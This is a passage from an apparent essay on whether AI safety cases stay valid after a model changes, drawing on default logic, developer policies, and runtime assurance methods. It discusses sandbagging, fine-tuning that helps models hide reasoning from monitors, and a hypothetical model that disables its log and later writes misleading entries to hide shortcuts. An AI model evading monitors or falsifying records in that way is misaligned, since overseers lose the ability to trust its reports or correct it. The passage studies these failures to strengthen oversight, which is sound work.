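Graydon's worry about false rigour is harder to answer. Suppose a developer published the same diagram without Volume, Sandbagging and Tools. Accident would defeat Outage, and Need, Lack and Safe would all be labelled "in". The developer could truthfully report that the case had survived a serious objection, and a reviewer who only checked the labels would find no mistake, because every label would be correct. A reviewer who read the evaluations before seeing the diagram would be much more likely to ask whether Gemini had been trying.

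## Does a safety verdict carry over to a changed model?

Phuong's team tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but expected their conclusion to hold for its immediate successors over about four months. Everyone who relies on a safety case after the tests end makes a similar presumption, at least that the current model still behaves like the one tested. In general, they presume that what was true stays true unless something changes it.

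### Why reasoners presume persistence

In *Perceptual Reasoning*, Pollock argues that nobody can reason about a changing world without presuming that things stay the same for a while. Suppose a robot has to read two meters and press a button to show which reading is higher, but can look at only one meter at a time. Whenever it looks at one meter, its information about the other is already out of date, so it can finish the task only if it presumes that the other reading hasn't changed. An overseer who combines Tuesday's test of M's hacking skill with Thursday's test of its honesty must likewise presume that M's hacking skill hasn't changed since Tuesday.

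Pollock argues that if something was true earlier, that is a defeasible reason to believe it is true now, and that this reason gets weaker as time passes. The reason applies only to fairly stable properties, such as the position of a parked car. M's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, are extremely stable because a stored file doesn't change on its own. M's behaviour in use is less stable because it also depends on M's users, tools and memory.

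### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed in 1986 that this presumption is surprisingly hard to formalise. Someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone fires the gun at a man who was alive at the start. Two defaults express persistence:

Loaded now : Loaded next / Loaded next

Alive now : Alive next / Alive next

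The theory also includes a law that a man shot with a loaded gun is dead afterwards. The sensible conclusion is that the man dies, but the theory has two extensions.

| Stage | Intended extension | Unwanted extension |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Loaded, alive | Loaded, alive |
| After waiting | Loaded, alive | Not loaded, alive |
| After firing | Dead | Alive |

The unwanted extension arises if the reasoner starts at the end of the story and applies the second default before concluding anything about the gun during the wait. The reasoner then concludes that the man is alive after the shot, so by the law, the gun can't have been loaded when it fired. That conclusion blocks the default that would have kept the gun loaded, and the reasoner is left with a gun that became unloaded during the wait for no known reason.

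Each extension breaks one presumption of persistence, and Reiter's logic provides no basis for preferring either. A cautious reasoner therefore can't conclude that the man dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in other logics and with other ways of representing time.

The same thing can happen to M. On Monday, M passes its tests and the developer confirms that a fine-tuning dataset contains harmful examples. The dataset sits in storage on Tuesday. On Wednesday the developer fine-tunes M on it, and on Thursday M goes into use. Suppose for simplicity that fine-tuning on harmful examples always makes M misbehave, although the experiments on emergent misalignment support only a weaker claim. In one extension, M misbehaves on Thursday. In the other, the harmful examples vanished from storage on Tuesday, so M still behaves well.

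Accepting only conclusions that appear in both extensions is safe for an overseer deciding whether to approve M, but not for an operator deciding whether to suspend it. The same is true of the contradictory defaults about the stopped log.

### Stating the causes of change

The main fix is to state what causes what and allow a change only if something caused it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can change M's behaviour, but nothing in the story could have removed the examples from storage.

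In default logic, the author can do this by writing the law as a rule that works only forwards:

Harmful and FineTuned : true / not Good

The justification "true" is always consistent, so nothing blocks the rule once its prerequisite holds. The reasoner can no longer infer from M's good behaviour on Thursday that the dataset was clean. The harmful examples therefore persist, the rule applies, and the only extension contains "not Good". Pollock reaches the same verdict by treating knowledge of a cause as an undercutting defeater. Knowing about the fine-tuning undercuts the presumption that M still behaves well, but that presumption does not undercut the one about the dataset.

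A one-way rule also leaves the theory with no extension if tests on Thursday show that M behaves well after all, because the rule still yields "not Good". The author can avoid this by having the rule conclude only that M has undergone a damaging change, which blocks the presumption of good behaviour. A separate default then predicts misbehaviour, and a test result can override it. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg propose a different repair, which makes a situation's abnormality independent of how the situation arose.

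People know nearly all the relevant causes for a gun but not for a neural network, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed. If a list of causes omits one, the repaired theory implies by default that M is unharmed even when that cause occurs. An overseer should instead list the changes known to be harmless and let any other change cancel the approval. The list could include correcting a typo in the user manual, but not a new round of training.

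Probabilities offer a way to avoid the all-or-nothing choice between keeping a safety verdict and withdrawing it. In *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, Dean and Kanazawa calculate how likely a fact is to remain true, given the events since it was established. Suppose each update to M has an independent 2% chance of damaging its conduct. A default rule would presume good behaviour after every update, but the chance that none of 20 updates did any damage is only 67%. This result depends on the 2% figure, which is difficult to justify.

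### Policies that presume the next model is like the last

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company "can assume" that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level.

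The card describes two uses of this rule. First, tests of Gemini 2.0 gave the company confidence that Gemini 2.5 would be below the critical levels. Tests of the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro confirmed this, though the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Second, for the May version, the company repeated some of the cyber tests and otherwise relied on the March results. Performance on the main cyber benchmark barely changed, with the May version solving 22 of 48 challenges and the March version 21. But the card also reports a significant improvement in coding, with one score rising from 70.4% to 75.6%. Coding skill matters for automating AI research, yet the card gives no new results for that risk, or for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities at issue in DeepMind's scheming case.

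*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the company's reasons. The paper assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. Results on broad benchmarks support this. In one study, scores extrapolated through a tenfold increase in computing power were off by at most 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks do sometimes jump, but a model rarely goes from guessing to above 90% in one step. The paper explicitly does not assume that progress is smooth over calendar time, because AI systems might speed up the research. A testing schedule measured in months therefore also assumes that computing power, research effort and data will not grow too quickly between tests.

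Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some small, low-risk releases. It counts later versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff look for such increases after each round of later training.

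Comparing each version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment is an important safeguard. If developers compared each version only with its immediate predecessor, 15 successive improvements of 5% could each look minor while the model's score more than doubled.

Another change in wording is less reassuring. The 2025 card describes alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, whereas the 2026 glossary calls them "marginally earlier". An overseer should ask how wide the margin is, though the change doesn't prove that the company moved any threshold.

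Anthropic's current promise of a new analysis for a "significantly more capable" model also leaves room for judgement. Its 2024 policy instead called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. An outsider with the right records could have checked whether either threshold had been reached.

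The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets a company skip some outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different risk scenarios, finds no more than minor increases on relevant benchmarks, and knows of no differences that would be expected to raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or apply the full requirements. The code therefore treats the model's safety verdict as dependent on the reference model's, though six months is a long time to keep a model in use after the justification for using it has failed.

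Companies can also choose a convenient model for comparison. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that had gone through a safety evaluation. Being weaker than a tested model is a good argument for inability only if the new model is weaker in every ability that matters for the risk, and lower scores on many benchmarks don't establish that.

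### The rule as a default

Google's 2025 rule could be written as follows:

BelowAlert and Successor : BelowCritical and not Jump / BelowCritical

BelowAlert means that the last tested model was below the alert threshold, Successor means that the new model arrived before the next scheduled test, and Jump means an exceptional increase in capability. The company can't apply the rule repeatedly to a series of untested models, because the rule requires a tested model below the alert threshold but concludes only that a model is below the critical level.

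Jump is in the justification, so the rule presumes that no jump has occurred unless somebody reports one. Outsiders can't report a jump in a model they haven't seen. The 2026 framework in effect moves part of this condition to the prerequisite, since staff have to look for a material increase. A stricter rule would also list other exceptions:

BelowAlert and Successor and NoJump : BelowCritical and not NewTools and not MoreMemory and not FasterProgress / BelowCritical

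NoJump must now be shown to hold. The other three conditions can still be presumed, but only where overseers could find out about a violation, for instance because the developer must report every new tool.

### What should defeat the presumption

Fine-tuning should defeat a safety verdict even if the training had nothing to do with safety. In April 2026, METR reported that a small amount of fine-tuning on instructions about how to write visible reasoning made four models better at controlling that reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, raising their average success from 2.9% to 8.8%. This rate is still low, but a model that can control its visible reasoning is better able to hide something from a monitor that reads it. A test of the monitor from before the fine-tuning would not show this change.

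Similar pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is weak evidence that a safety verdict on one model applies to another. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that treated them as one model because of their pretraining would have missed that gain.

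New tools or longer memory can affect whether a safety verdict still holds, even if the weights stay the same. A model that couldn't move money yesterday may be able to today because somebody connected it to a payment system. A model with longer memory could combine clues from many sessions about how it is monitored. An organisation that builds on another company's model may not even know that the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give this as one reason why the traditional practice of certifying a fixed configuration no longer works.

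Faster progress can make a testing schedule too infrequent, because models change more between tests. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed measurements that Pachocki (2026) had published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If a developer tested every six months at the old rate, the loss would fall by about 0.011 between tests. At the new rate, the same fall takes about 26 days.

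gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the jump may be a one-off. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied a backlog of research all at once. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason not to extrapolate the new rate. It doesn't rescue a six-month schedule that was in force when the backlog arrived, since a sudden release of stored-up progress is exactly what such a schedule would miss.

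Loss can also miss changes in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it would not have registered most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Other measures can give conflicting results too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but not on the fourth, which was based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. A developer should therefore check the safety margin separately for each risk. Google DeepMind's framework says that the company "may" test more often if progress makes its margin inadequate, but "must" would be better for an overseer.

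All these rules concern a model's abilities, but Argument A is about how M will behave, and smooth growth in ability is no evidence that M's behavior stays the same. After fine-tuning on harmful data, a model can have much the same skills and use them very differently.

### Safety cases that update

Rebuilding a whole safety case after every change would be slow, so several researchers propose cases that people or software can update one part at a time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state which model version and uses a case covers, and what would trigger a reassessment, such as a wider deployment or new information about threats. *R-BED* (2026) adds an expiry date to each approval. When something invalidates the evidence, or the date arrives, reviewers renew the approval, restrict it or stop the system. The proposal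 still needs testing, but an expiry date has the advantage that an outdated approval lapses even if the overseer does nothing.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method for finding which parts of an assurance case an update affects and which evidence to replace first. After M's fine-tuning, the claims about M's conduct would no longer be supported, but the claim that M cannot reach the machine that stores its log would still hold if nobody had changed the permissions. Sorting claims this way requires the case to record what each claim rests on, which deductive cases do well.

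Lee and colleagues also describe an argument from a model's predecessors, in which the developer infers that a new version is safe because earlier versions were safe in use for over a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks. They acknowledge that the argument depends on how representative the benchmarks are. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns systems that learn to predict their surroundings, states more bluntly, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update."

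Other proposals keep adjusting confidence while a system runs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. The method is cautious in that confidence rises gradually while an indicator stays within its limit but drops at once when it doesn't.

### A fix that removes only the symptom

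Suppose a model M sometimes switches off its log to avoid leaving a record of its shortcuts, and an indicator counts how often the log is switched off. The developer trains M until the log never stops, but M now writes misleading entries in it. The indicator shows no further problems because it doesn't count misleading entries.

Under a simplified rule of the kind Zacchi proposes, a violation halves confidence, and each clean week removes a tenth of the remaining doubt. Confidence starts at 60%, falls to 30% when the log stops, and climbs to 91% after 20 clean weeks. But the training would have kept the log running whether or not it removed M's motive for hiding shortcuts. The clean weeks are equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem they should leave confidence at 30%.

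The fix is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater for the indicator. The log is still running, but this no longer supports the claim that M is honest about its work. A safety case that updates automatically will not reflect this unless someone enters the fix as a defeater. In the peralice experiments, Fable 5.2's better behaviour on honeypots did not carry over to other tasks, which suggests that the danger is real, whatever its cause there.

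A developer could instead argue that the fix removed the cause. Lee and colleagues illustrate this kind of argument with a program that kept crashing. Engineers considered memory leaks, corrupted data and overheating, found evidence of leaks, and repaired the program's memory management. The crashes then stopped, which was good evidence for their diagnosis because the repair would not have stopped crashes caused by overheating. By contrast, training M to keep its log running would remove the symptom under almost any diagnosis, so the developer needs a test whose result depends on which diagnosis is correct, such as comparing M's log entries with records from another machine.

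Suppose this comparison detects a dishonest M 70% of the time and never flags an honest one. A clean result would raise confidence that M is honest from 30% to 59%, and a clean result from a second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to 83%. If the developer then trained M on the results, the checks could lose their value just as the log indicator did. An overseer should therefore keep some checks out of the developer's training and replace any that leak into it.
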